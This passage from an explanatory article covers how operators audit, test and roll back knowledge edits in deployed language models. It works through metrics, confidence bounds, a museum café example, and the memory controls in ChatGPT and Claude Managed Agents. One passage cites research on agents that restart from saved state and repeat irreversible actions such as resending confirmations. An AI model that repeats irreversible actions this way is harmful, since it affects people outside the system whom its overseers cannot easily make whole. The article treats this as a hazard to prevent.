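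Building the replayed store twice with different random seeds shows how much variation to expect between faithful replays. If the rolled-back store differs from a replay by much more than that, something has gone wrong.

### Answer agreement and KL divergence

Answer agreement is the share of questions to which two systems give the same answer. In the table, the store with the deleted key agrees with the replay on four of five questions, or 80%. Researchers often compare only the next token, which can miss differences between opening times because 10:00 and 10:30 may begin with the same token.

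High agreement can also mean that the edit never changed much. Before Jiang and colleagues reversed any edits in GPT2-XL, the edited model's next token already matched the original model's on 21% of their selected CounterFact facts with ROME and 47% with MEMIT. A rollback procedure that did nothing would have scored the same. In the first group, the operator should therefore count only questions whose answers the edit had changed.

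Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities instead of final answers:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the replayed store gives answer a, Q(a) is the probability after the rollback, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the café question produces these:

| Answer | Replayed store (P) | After the rollback (Q) |
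|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 09:00 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Anything else | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With natural logarithms, and treating "anything else" as one answer, the divergence is 0.90 × log(0.90/0.55) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.37), or about 0.38. Both systems answer 11:00, but 09:00 is still much more likely than it should be. A shared adapter may have retained some of its training on edit 3, and a small change of wording might bring that answer back.

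Jiang and colleagues' results have a similar gap. For ROME edits to GPT2-XL on zsRE, re-editing did as well as deleting the strongest parts of the matrix on next-token agreement, but its average divergence was 0.194, compared with 0.006 for deletion.

### How many tests are enough

If a procedure fails on a share p of questions, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

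p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests, all passed | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Luo and colleagues report four successful deletions for SoLA, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. They kept only one edit, so their result is also compatible with deletions damaging up to 95% of the remaining edits. SoLA's design makes such rates implausible, but the demonstration is too small to rule them out.

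These bounds assume no failures at all. One failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The tests must also be independent, and ten rewordings of one question usually aren't, because they tend to match the same key and pass or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of rewordings per edit and r is the correlation between their results. With 30 edits, ten rewordings per edit and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 5%.

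Each bound applies only to the kind of question in the sample. Even if 300 tests on unrelated questions all pass, the failure rate among neighbouring edits could still be high, so each of the four groups needs a separate count.

### Following one bad answer

Suppose a visitor complains that the system gave 09:00 as the café's opening time, but the door stayed locked until 10:30.

The operator first reproduces the answer using the visitor's exact question, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the model and store versions recorded in the trace. If the system chooses its answers partly at random, one attempt may not be enough. A fault that affects 5% of answers has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 attempts, and it takes 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

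The trace points to edit 3, and rerunning the question without it confirms the cause. The log lists the source as an email from the café manager. The operator rings the manager, who explains that the kitchen staff arrive at 09:00 and the café opens at 10:30. The call matters as much as the trace, because a rollback alone would restore 11:00, which is also wrong.

Next, the operator disables edit 3 without deleting it, so that a mistaken diagnosis is easy to reverse. In a text store, the operator marks the record as inactive. In SoLA, the operator takes the key out of the table and leaves the module on the disk. In GRACE, the search has to skip the café's key. Setting that key's radius to 0 is not enough, because it would still be the nearest key to edit 2's question, and the question would go to the base model even if the operator had restored the museum key's radius to 2. The operator should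 also clear any cached answers.

The live system now answers 11:00, which is still wrong, but a visitor who arrives half an hour late can at least get in. If the bad answer had been Anna Weber's home address, the operator should have disabled the edit before reproducing the fault on a private copy.

The operator then runs the four groups of questions, reviews any edits that relied on edit 3, and adds a new edit with the correct time, 10:30. After that, the operator checks the remaining edits again, because in GRACE the new edit can shrink neighbouring radii as the old one did. Deleting edit 3 can wait until the retention period ends, unless someone has a right to have its content erased sooner.

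The log should record the removal as a new event, with the reason, the person responsible, the test results and the new store version. Rewriting edit 3's original record would make it impossible to explain why visitors got 09:00.

Correcting the store doesn't correct the information visitors have already received. Ding and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rollback: restoring stored information, compensating for a partly finished task, and undoing an effect outside the system. They consider the third kind the rarest and most important. If the museum's system had put 09:00 in booking confirmations, the operator could use the traces to find the visitors who received them. A replay must not send the confirmations again. Ding and colleagues describe this hazard in agents that restart from a saved state, issue slightly different requests and repeat irreversible actions as a result.

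### When no edit caused the fault

Sometimes the trace shows that no entry applied. Switching off the whole store and asking again helps to separate the possible causes:

| Did an entry apply? | Wrong answer with the store off? | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The edit is false, or the system used it outside its scope | Roll back the edit or narrow its scope |
| Yes | Yes | The model ignored the edit, or the edit repeats the model's own mistake | Compare the edit's text with the answer |
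| No, but the log has a relevant edit | Yes | The search missed the edit | Fix the search or add the visitor's wording |
| No, and the log has no relevant edit | Yes | The base model is wrong | Add a new edit |
| No | No | Something the trace doesn't cover, such as a cache or a summary | Extend the trace and try again |

In the third and fourth cases, deleting edits cannot help, but an operator in a hurry might still remove the edit that looks most similar to the question. For example, if a visitor asks about the museum shop and gets 11:00, removing edit 1 would leave the shop's answer unchanged and make the museum's answer wrong.

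The base model is wrong about everything in this museum, so the operator could end up filing an edit for the shop, the cloakroom, the library and each gallery. At some point, further training may be easier than another hundred edits.

### Training stored edits into the weights

An operator might also train a new version of the model on the stored edits, so that the system has less to search. Once the new model has learned from edit 1 that the museum opens at 10:00, it can give that answer without the store. Deleting edit 1 in a later rollback then doesn't change the answer. The trace shows no entry for that answer, just as it shows none for what the model learned in its original training.

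The rollback test can miss this too. If the operator replays the log without edit 1 on the new model, the replayed store also returns 10:00, so the two results match exactly. A valid reference needs a model that was also trained without edit 1. Retraining one is expensive, so a practical substitute is the last model from before that training run, with all the other edits replayed on it.

The log should therefore list the edits that went into each training run, and the operator should keep the earlier model. The operator would also be wise to leave out edits that the museum may have to withdraw, such as personal details, or that will soon expire, such as summer opening hours. If a trained-in edit turns out to be false, the quickest repair is a new stored edit with the right answer. This doesn't remove the error from the weights, so any question that the new edit fails to match will still get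 the false answer.

Adding finished adapters directly to the weights is easier to reverse than training on the edits. For SoLA's three museum modules, the layer's new weights would be

W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃

SoLA's modules don't depend on each other, so whatever the order of the edits, subtracting B₃A₃ leaves the weights the operator would have had without edit 3, apart from rounding. The drawback is that the modules would now act on every input, not just on questions near their keys, so they could change many unrelated answers.

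### Memory controls in deployed systems

Some companies already offer controls of this kind, but for notes about users and tasks rather than corrections to a model's facts. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two designs. The older one keeps a list of separate memories, much like a text store. The newer one continually updates a broader summary, using a background process that Bonifacic (2026) calls "dreaming" in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.

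Users can read and correct the summary, but it doesn't include everything ChatGPT can draw on. In May 2026, OpenAI added a display of the memories and past chats behind a personalized answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI warns that this display may not show every factor that shaped the answer.

To remove a fact, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat in which they first mentioned it, and any other source that contains it. Deleting only the chat may leave the saved memory in place, and the option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references without deleting the source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. For personal accounts, it may also use remembered information to improve its models if the user has that setting on, and deleting a memory later cannot undo what a model has already learned from it.

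Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running AI agents, gives developers something closer to an edit log. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, every change to a memory adds a version that records the kind of change and who made it. If an agent made the change, the version records the session but not the user who started it, so the operator has to look up the user separately. An update that changes nothing adds no version, so if two museum employees submitted the same text for the same memory, the history would show only the first submission.

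Deleting a memory leaves its earlier versions in the history for at least a set retention period. The operator has to redact a version to remove its content. Redaction also removes the content's hash, so nobody can use the hash to check guesses about what the content was.

In its product announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic promises that developers can roll back to an earlier version of a memory. According to the website i-SCOOP, the service had no separate restore command in April 2026, so a developer had to fetch the old text and write it back. This restores only that memory, so if an agent had already used the bad version to write other memories, the developer would have to find and correct those too.

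### What an edit log is worth

These products show that versioned records are practical, but not how much they help with corrections. Anthropic reports that Rakuten's agents made 97% fewer first-pass errors and that Wisedocs sped up document verification by 30%. Both figures are customers' claims about giving agents a memory, and neither isolates the effect of the audit log or rollback. A direct test would give two groups of operators the same store with the same planted errors, but only one group the log. It would measure how long each group took to correct the errors and how many good edits each group broke.

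A log may save little time in finding one bad entry. An operator who can switch entries off can find it without a log or a trace by halving the set of possible entries with each rerun, which takes about ten reruns for 1,000 entries. The log helps more after the entry is found. Once the café manager's email proves unreliable, the operator can look up every other edit that relied on it and check them before anyone complains. A halving search can't find those edits in advance, because it starts from a question the model has already answered wrongly.

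Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works, of which 269 dealt with retrieval, but only 88 with auditing and 27 with any form of rollback.

Some operators will have to keep records even if doing so saves them no time. Once the relevant rules of the European Union's AI Act apply, Article 12 will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include some used in recruitment, education and law enforcement, but normally not a museum's visitor service. The article covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. Traces of answers fit that description more directly than an edit log, although an investigator would often need both.

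A log records what someone changed, but not whether the change was true. Edit 3 had a named source, an author and a date, but it was wrong, because the café opened at 10:30. A tidy record might even make a false edit look more trustworthy. The operator could find whom to ring from the log, but it would have been better to make that call before the edit went live. Ding and colleagues suggest holding new information in quarantine until someone has checked its source and authority, a stage that 87 of the works they coded address.

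A log also stores sensitive content in another place. Ding and colleagues found no settled way to reconcile an append-only history, which exposes tampering, with a person's request to delete something from it. Separate encryption keys and redaction reduce the conflict but don't remove it, since an investigator can't read content that the operator has destroyed. The museum could let most staff search the sources and dates of edits but restrict access to personal details, though this would slow investigations that need those details.

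An edit log's most basic limitation is that it covers only the edits, while most of a visitor service's answers come from the base model. The log can still help an operator decide whether a fault comes from the store or the base model. That becomes harder each time the operator trains stored edits into the weights, because switching off the store then no longer restores the unedited model.
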